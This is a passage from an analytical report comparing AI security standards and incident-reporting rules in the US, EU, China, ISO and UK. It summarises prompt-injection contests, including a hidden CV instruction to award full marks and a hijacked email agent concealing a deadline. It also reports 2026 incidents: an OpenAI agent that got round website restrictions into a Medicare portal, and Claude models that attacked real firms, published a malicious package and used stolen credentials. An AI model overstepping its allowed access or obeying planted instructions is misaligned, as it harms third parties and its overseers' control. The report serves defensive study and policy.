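Each level has a *control baseline*, a set of safeguards from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. An agency starts with the baseline for a system's level and adjusts it to that system. According to NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, a minimum set of controls is mandatory for federal systems, including those that a contractor runs for an agency. Other organisations may use the baselines voluntarily. The US therefore already has a binding security baseline that covers AI in federal agencies, although NIST wrote it for computers in general.

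Rating a system by its impact avoids a weakness of the EU's list of high-risk uses. A shop's chatbot that can open customer accounts and issue refunds would get a higher rating than one that only answers questions about deliveries. The effect on individuals also counts, so an agency would have to consider an applicant who loses a place on a shortlist. But the agency rates its own system and saves money if the rating is low.

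### Adapting the controls to AI

In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of *control overlays* for AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a set of controls for a particular situation, usually made by adjusting a baseline. The planned overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, AI agents and the work of AI developers.

The most detailed text so far is an outline of the predictive AI overlay, which NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop. One of its two examples is very close to the Leeds firm's product. In it, an organisation uses AI to scan CVs, predict candidates' success and carry out the first round of screening, then updates the model with interview and hiring results.

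NIST worked from its catalogue of attacks on machine learning and looked for existing controls that would help against each one. It gives 11 controls as worked examples. Five are already in the moderate baseline, and NIST mostly explains how to apply them to AI. For "least privilege", for instance, it says an organisation should consider giving each training process and monitoring agent its own identity, with access only to the data it needs. The other six, which go beyond the moderate baseline, include threat modelling by the developer and measures to stop attackers extracting training data through a model's answers.

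Some of the advice will not work well for language models. NIST suggests checking inputs for system commands much as software checks for SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands through a web form. A filter can look for the fixed grammar of database commands, but a sentence in a CV telling a language model to award full marks is harder to detect because it is ordinary English. The outline is for predictive models, so the generative AI overlay may deal with this, and NIST says organisations can combine overlays. The Leeds firm would need both overlays, because its tool makes predictions with a language model.

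The outline also assumes that every AI system has a moderate impact. That suits recruitment but not uses such as setting drug doses, where a manipulated answer could kill someone. A hospital could start from the high baseline, but it would have no AI-specific advice for that level. NIST asked for comments on the assumption and said it might revise it.

The overlays are optional, and NIST tells organisations to borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions" as apply to them. They are also late. NIST planned to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, then moved this to between April and June 2026. No full draft seems to have appeared by early December. In late October, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only the January outline. The new title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order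 of 29 September directed federal agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence". In January, NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

The Cyber AI Profile is a companion project for managers that applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes, to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. According to NIST, the draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. An organisation can use the profile to set priorities, then look to the overlays for specific controls. NIST held three online working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026, and its *Cyber SI Profile* gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

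### Standards for agents

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests frontier models, asked for evidence by 9 March on how to measure and improve the security of agent systems. *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports this request; it was published by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards in the US. In February CAISI started the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative aims to help industry write standards, support open-source protocols for agents, and fund or carry out research on agents' security and identity.

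So far the initiative seems to have produced no security requirements for agents. The most useful recent document is a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and defences against them, which NIST's cybersecurity programme released on 9 November. NIST (2026) intends the catalogue to give other standards a common vocabulary and is taking comments until 18 December. In October, NIST and two other agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

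### State laws and defence contracts

No federal law sets a security baseline for private AI developers, but three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders.

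The law is useful mainly because a company can no longer quietly drop a security promise. It does not specify how strong the protection has to be, so a developer that described weak security honestly and kept to its description would seem to comply. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign state could steal a developer's best model and the developer could have nothing to report under that heading.

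New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could presumably check whether a company limits access to its weights as it claims. None of these laws would apply to a firm the size of the one in Leeds.

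Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI contractors and add it to its procurement rules. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* mentions this instruction alongside NIST's work. No finished contract clause seems to be public yet. Once there is one, companies that want defence work will have to comply with it, even where NIST's overlays are optional.

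### China's standard covers what a model says

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the registration of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, so a company that needs to register such a service has good reason to follow it.

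The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety". The drafters' English title uses "security requirements", while the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses "safety". Most of the standard concerns the content of training data and answers. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The first group includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image.

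A provider must sample every source of training data and reject any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". To test the model's answers, it must also build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and update it every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. Two smaller banks test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first bank, which it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those in the second, which it should answer. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and beliefs, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

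These are the kind of numbers that are missing from ETSI's baseline, but they can hide a serious gap. The bank needs only 50 questions on each of the political and discrimination risks. If a model failed every question on one of them and passed all the others, its expected score would be:

1 − 50 ÷ 2,000 = 97.5%

It would pass easily. The refusal test has the same problem. Its bank of 500 questions can include as few as 20 on a given risk, so a model that refused none of those 20 could still refuse 96% overall. A minimum score for each risk would fix this. However, the 90% figure applies to the model's answers before the provider's filters remove anything, so users should see fewer bad answers than it suggests.

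The standard also covers security in ETSI's sense of the term. Providers must separate the systems that train a model from those that run it, look for backdoors, check their code for vulnerabilities and monitor inputs for injection attacks. But assessors check these measures mostly by reading policies, technical plans and logs. The standard sets no pass mark for resisting attacks, so a service could get an excellent score for content and still follow instructions hidden in an uploaded file.

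CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. However, some of these companies, including Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped to write the standard. Its preface names the drafting organisations and the individual drafters, while CEN-CENELEC's committee on AI doesn't publish such a list.

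### ISO's guidance and its certificates

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, in October 2026, after about four years of work. It covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, according to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary by an information security consultancy. For each threat, about a page explains how the attack works, what it could do to the organisation, and how to detect and limit it. An annex shows which attacks threaten which assets at each stage of a system's life.

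IsecT criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely leaving out insiders, bugs and accidents. It also points out that the standard covers threats that concern a system's owner, rather than its users or third parties. The standard would therefore help the Leeds firm deal with applicants who cheat, but would probably offer less guidance on the firm's obligations to the applicants they displace.

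ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so no auditor can certify that a company conforms to it. A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security, or ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI. Both set requirements for a *management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews an organisation uses to manage security or AI. An outside auditor interviews staff, samples records and, if satisfied, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a check each year. The certificate covers the organisation or a stated part of it, not the product, so a buyer still needs the test report.

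### Testing before release

Almost every text tells developers to test a system before they release it. The table shows how differently they treat this one control.

| Text | What it asks for | Who sets the pass mark | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's overlay outline | Threat modelling, quality measures and possibly penetration testing | The organisation | Records that an official reviews before allowing a federal system to operate |
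| California's frontier law | An assessment of catastrophic risks | The developer | A published framework, and a summary when the model is released |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | At least 1,000 questions, plus refusal tests | The standard | Test results and documents, judged compliant or non-compliant |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A process for security testing, unless the firm justifies leaving it out | The firm | A certificate for the management system |
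| ISO/IEC 42001 | Documented checks of the AI system, with criteria | The firm | A certificate for the management system |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Advice on each attack | Nobody | None |
| ETSI's EN 304 223 | A security test of every released model | The developer | No agreed method yet |
| CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 (draft) | Tests against several kinds of attack | Probably the provider | Technical documentation |

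The Leeds firm could offer a US agency its test, in which 10 of 200 doctored CVs fooled the tool, as evidence, and the agency would decide whether 5% is acceptable for its purpose. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor would check whether the firm had followed its testing procedure and dealt with the failures. In China, the result would count for very little, even if the standard applied to the tool, because a doctored CV that gets an undeserved high score does not produce any of the political or discriminatory content in the question bank. The firm would have to start again with at least 2,000 questions unrelated to hidden instructions.

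### Mapping and mutual recognition

A *mapping* is a table that matches the requirements of one document with similar ones in another. All the rows above could appear in a mapping under "test before release". Such a mapping would save the Leeds firm some reading and show which of its records it might reuse. NIST makes mappings to other bodies' standards partly to find gaps in its own catalogue. NIST (2025) has also suggested mapping its controls to its guidance for AI developers if it has the resources.

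*Mutual recognition* is an agreement between authorities to accept each other's results. If the US and China had one for AI testing, a service that passed in one country would not need another test in the other. A mapping cannot achieve this, because it records only that two requirements cover the same subject. They may still differ in what they measure and how good a result has to be. The mapping correctly matches NIST's quality measures to China's question bank by subject, but a result from one could not replace a result from the other.

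A common framework gives US agencies a basis for accepting each other's assessment evidence and decisions to authorise a system, because they use the same catalogue of controls and have the same legal duties. Singapore and Finland have also recognised each other's security labels for smart consumer devices since 2021, so a manufacturer with one country's label can get the other's without repeating the tests. Both countries had based their labels on EN 303 645, the European standard that grew out of Britain's code for such devices.

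An equivalent for AI would need much more than a shared text. The authorities would have to agree on which attacks to try, how often to try them and what success rate is tolerable for each use. They would need testers that both trusted, probably through accreditation, and access to enough of the test records to investigate a suspicious result. They would also have to decide what happens when a supplier replaces the model inside a product, a problem that rarely arises with smart doorbells. Finally, the authorities would need legal power to accept foreign results. An EU authority cannot give a product a presumption of conformity solely because an American agency was satisfied with it.

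One authority can recognise another's rules in part, or without the other doing the same. California's law allows the state's emergency office to accept reports made under federal rules in place of its own incident reports, if the federal rules are at least as strict. Countries could begin similarly by accepting each other's test evidence while still deciding for themselves what is good enough. The Leeds firm could then run its test on the 200 CVs once, in an agreed format, and each authority could apply its own limit to the result.

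Politics could prevent even that. CAISI, renamed CAISSI after the September order, is supposed to help industry develop voluntary standards. But it is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It may therefore welcome other countries' acceptance of American tests but be less willing to accept theirs. After the White House asked companies in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI, even close allies could not take cooperation on testing for granted.

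### One regime or several

The best argument for a single regime is that attackers use the same techniques everywhere, so testing for hidden instructions, for example, under three sets of rules adds little security. Repeated testing costs a small firm relatively more than a large one, and the money would often be better spent fixing the problems the first test found. Different rules also make it harder for buyers to compare products.

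But countries also disagree about values and how much risk to accept. No democratic government could accept a test that penalises a model for criticising socialism, and China is unlikely to drop it. Even governments with similar values may reasonably tolerate different levels of risk in recruitment or policing. A worldwide regime would need every country's consent and might end up as vague as the 2023 guidelines.

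Having several regimes also lets standards bodies correct each other's mistakes. China's standard shows that a numerical pass mark is workable, at least for content. NIST rates a system by the harm its failure would do, while CEN-CENELEC's draft lists defences against particular attacks under separate headings. If there had been only one text and it had omitted indirect prompt injection, firms everywhere might have overlooked that attack. But this benefit depends on standards bodies borrowing from each other, and it doesn't help a firm that has to comply with every regime this year.

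It makes sense for governments to agree on definitions of attacks, methods of testing and a standard form for results, while each country decides for itself which content to ban and how much risk to accept. Definitions are the easiest place to start, and the timing is good because ISO/IEC 27090 has just come out, NIST is still taking comments on its catalogue of attacks on agents, and CEN-CENELEC have not yet published the final version of their standard. If the three bodies defined indirect prompt injection in the same way, a supplier would at least know it was testing for the same attack in each market.

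## 2026: tests and incidents that exposed gaps in the baselines

Even if every standards body defined indirect prompt injection the same way, a supplier would still have to decide how much resistance it could promise. The best public evidence comes from competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents for prize money, two of which AISI sponsored.

### How often hidden instructions succeed

The earlier contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants attacked agents built on 22 models, either by chatting with them or by planting instructions in material the agents would read. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also sponsors, and AISI and its American counterpart coordinated the judging.

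The later contest dealt only with planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers designed 41 scenarios with AISI and several AI companies. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as email or home controls, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

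Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against tool-using agents (4.8%), followed by agents operating a computer (3.1%) and those working on code (2.5%). A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance, and Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more.

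These rates probably overstate the danger from a single malicious message, because participants could read the conversation before they attacked and knew which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would often have to guess. But participants could not adapt to the agent's replies over several turns, as a real attacker sometimes can.

The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gray Swan, which runs the contest, held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company has since added a three-week challenge that tests agents together with the software that surrounds them in commercial use, which should give a more realistic picture.

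### Why a pass mark is hard to write

The same contest produced very different figures for the same model, depending on what Dziemian and colleagues counted.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts in the contest | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Success of attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 13 of 37 (35%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |

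If a standard allowed a success rate of up to 10%, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pass on the first measure and fail badly on the second. Even Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, would fail on the third.

The attacker's persistence matters too. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the contest gave no sign that participants were running out of ideas. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after:

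ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.995 ≈ 138 attempts at a 0.5% success rate

ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.915 ≈ 8 attempts at an 8.5% success rate

These numbers are only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and nobody beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the scenarios, but sending 138 emails costs almost nothing.

Skill matters at least as much. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A tester with that collection would report a far higher success rate than one who quickly wrote a few attacks. Attackers who adapted their methods have also beaten defences whose designers had reported an attack success rate of zero.

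A meaningful pass mark would therefore have to specify how skilled the testers are, what they know about the system, whether they can adapt and how many attempts they make. A comparison between models is easier to defend, because the models' ranking stayed largely stable during the contest. A buyer can reasonably prefer the model that did best in a recent round, but its percentage does not measure the risk in the finished product.

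### Limiting the damage instead

One reply is that a baseline can assume some attacks will succeed. It can then require limited permissions, so that a hijacked agent can do little harm, and monitoring, so that somebody notices the attack. Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences outside the model, such as restricting what an agent can do and preventing untrusted text from controlling its actions.

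An auditor can compare an agent's permissions with its job without attacking anything, and the check stays useful when somebody invents a new attack.

But limited permissions would not have stopped many of the attacks in the contest, because the organisers chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work. In one scenario, an email assistant marked a message about an important contract deadline as read, which its normal work may well require it to be able to do. The online shop from earlier sections has the same problem if its chatbot needs to issue refunds. The shop could cap the amount the chatbot can refund and have a person approve anything larger, which would reduce the loss but not prevent the attack.

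Monitoring is also difficult because the user may see only a normal-looking answer, and the full record of an agent's actions is often too long for a person to check. Most of the monitoring therefore has to be automatic. Even so, the reply is largely right, because a baseline can already require spending caps, approval for risky actions and automatic alerts, while nobody can yet write a pass mark that would mean the same thing for every product.

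Two cases in 2026 tested these controls in a different way, because no outsider had hijacked the agents.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an agent in an internal OpenAI test was researching public spending on medicine. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, a website refused some of the agent's requests, and it got around the restrictions. It reached the infrastructure behind a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and wrote files to an internal server. The agent saw unpublished statistics and internal file names, but the portal held no individual patients' data, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

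OpenAI found the breach on 11 August while looking for misbehaviour by its models. It told Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, on 10 September, by emailing an inbox that researchers use to report vulnerabilities. That was 84 days after the breach and 30 days after OpenAI found it. OpenAI said it had needed the time to establish the facts. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. He also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

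### Claude models outside their test environment

Anthropic's incidents came from security exercises, built by the security company Irregular, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains.

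Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. It also used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

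Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It searched 141,006 test runs, found the three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

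In July, Anthropic described the incidents as mainly an operational failure. In its September alignment assessment, it was more critical of the models, concluding that they had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic recreated one kind of misconfigured exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

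### The two cases and the ETSI standard

Four requirements in EN 304 223 bear directly on these incidents.

| Requirement | OpenAI's agent | The Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Grant only the permissions a system needs on other systems | Needed the web for its task, but had no permission to enter the portal's internal systems | Did not need the internet, but had access by mistake |
| Keep development and tuning in separate environments | Used live websites | Ran apart from Anthropic's sensitive systems, but with an open route to the internet |
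| Log actions | OpenAI found the breach after 54 days | Anthropic found the oldest incident after about seven months |
| Create, test and maintain an incident plan | Victim told 30 days after discovery | First three victims told three days after discovery |

The permissions rule fits the Claude cases better than the Medicare one. Anthropic had no reason to give its models internet access, and telling them in their instructions that they had none was no substitute for a technical block. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agent did need to visit websites. Limits on the kinds of request it could send might have kept it out of the portal, but ETSI's rule covers permissions that have been granted, and nobody had given the agent permission to enter the portal.

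ETSI's rule on separate environments mostly protects the developer's own data. Anthropic seems to have achieved similar protection, since the exercises had no access to customer data or the company's sensitive internal systems. But the environment did not protect everyone else from the models. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

Testers cannot always isolate a model, however. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of AISI's own security tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A test without the internet may reveal too little about how an agent behaves in ordinary use, so testers need a way to stop the agent as well as contain it.

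Both companies kept enough records to reconstruct what had happened, which is all that ETSI's logging provision requires. The delays are good evidence that ETSI should also require log analysis instead of only recommending it. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic later tried several monitors on the records. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Monitoring requirements should therefore cover an agent's actions as well as the reasons it gives.

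Finally, ETSI requires an incident plan but sets no deadline for telling victims, so OpenAI could have met the standard's requirements on incident plans and still waited a month. ETSI also recommends supporting end-users and affected entities after an incident, but Services Australia was not an end-user and did not meet ETSI's odd definition of an affected entity.

### Whether a test is in scope

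ETSI did not design its standard for academics who build and test AI systems only for research and will not deploy them. This exclusion very probably does not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, because both are companies and Anthropic ran its exercises as part of preparing models for release. The internal research model is a harder case if Anthropic never meant to deploy it, but on a strict reading the exclusion applies only to academics.

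A company could make a better argument from the wording of individual provisions. For example, the logging duty falls on system operators, who deploy or maintain a system, and a developer might say that a trial is not a deployment. The testing provisions require developers to test what they release, but do not require them to contain the test. ETSI seems to have thought of testing as a way to find danger, without considering that a test could itself be dangerous.

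Anthropic now argues that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system that runs its models. ETSI could turn this into a short provision. Before testing a model without its usual safeguards, a developer would have to check every route to the internet, list the allowed targets and set up live monitoring that can stop the test.

The EU's AI Act also has a research exemption, but whether it covers such tests is disputed. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, and a developer can reasonably argue that an internal capability test qualifies. However, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that enters a government's live systems is plainly operating in those conditions.

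Neither argument is conclusive. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, partly to check that it complies with the law, which hardly describes a security exercise that reached the internet by accident. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks from the models' development as well as their use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt, so the narrower reading of the exemption seems better for the most capable models. The Commission could clarify in guidance how it reads the two articles together.

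### Britain's plans for reporting incidents

Narayan, the AI minister, said on 12 October that an attack like the one on Australia was "likely, if not inevitable" in the UK. He announced that DCMS, NCSC and AISI would work out how to contain and respond to incidents involving agents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Ministers would also use frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers did. The government was still only "exploring" how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Tech.eu, 2026, *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety*).

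The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require essential services and other regulated organisations to notify their regulator and NCSC within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and to send a report within 72 hours, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* records that in February 2026 a minister rejected amendments on AI incidents, saying the bill was "technology-agnostic" and should not prioritise one source of risk.

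By the autumn the government had changed its mind. It tabled an amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment was meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and secondary legislation would set out the details after a consultation. The House of Lords added a clause on AI agents, and MPs debated the bill in late November. The clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, according to *Cyber security*, an opinion piece by Miller, whose company monitors its own agents. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

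Critics disagree about whether the clause does too much or too little. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller thinks it is too weak, because companies would not have to report near misses. Both could be right, since the government might gain wide powers to investigate an incident but not hear about it in time to use them.

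Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute had warned in October that a reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident and not to AI companies, according to ITPro. Services Australia had not detected the breach of its portal, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed theirs either. A 24-hour reporting period that starts when the victim learns of a breach would not have started until the developer got in touch.

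A duty on developers would work better. Under a 24-hour deadline starting from its own discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 12 August, about four weeks earlier than it did. This deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, therefore argues that mandatory reporting needs to come with proper oversight of agents while they run. Her company may have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the dates in both cases support it.

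Some peers wanted Parliament to go further. Lionel Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and John Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government resisted, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The bill does not seem to have become law by early December. Even once it has, the consultation and secondary legislation will decide much of what companies must report about their agents.
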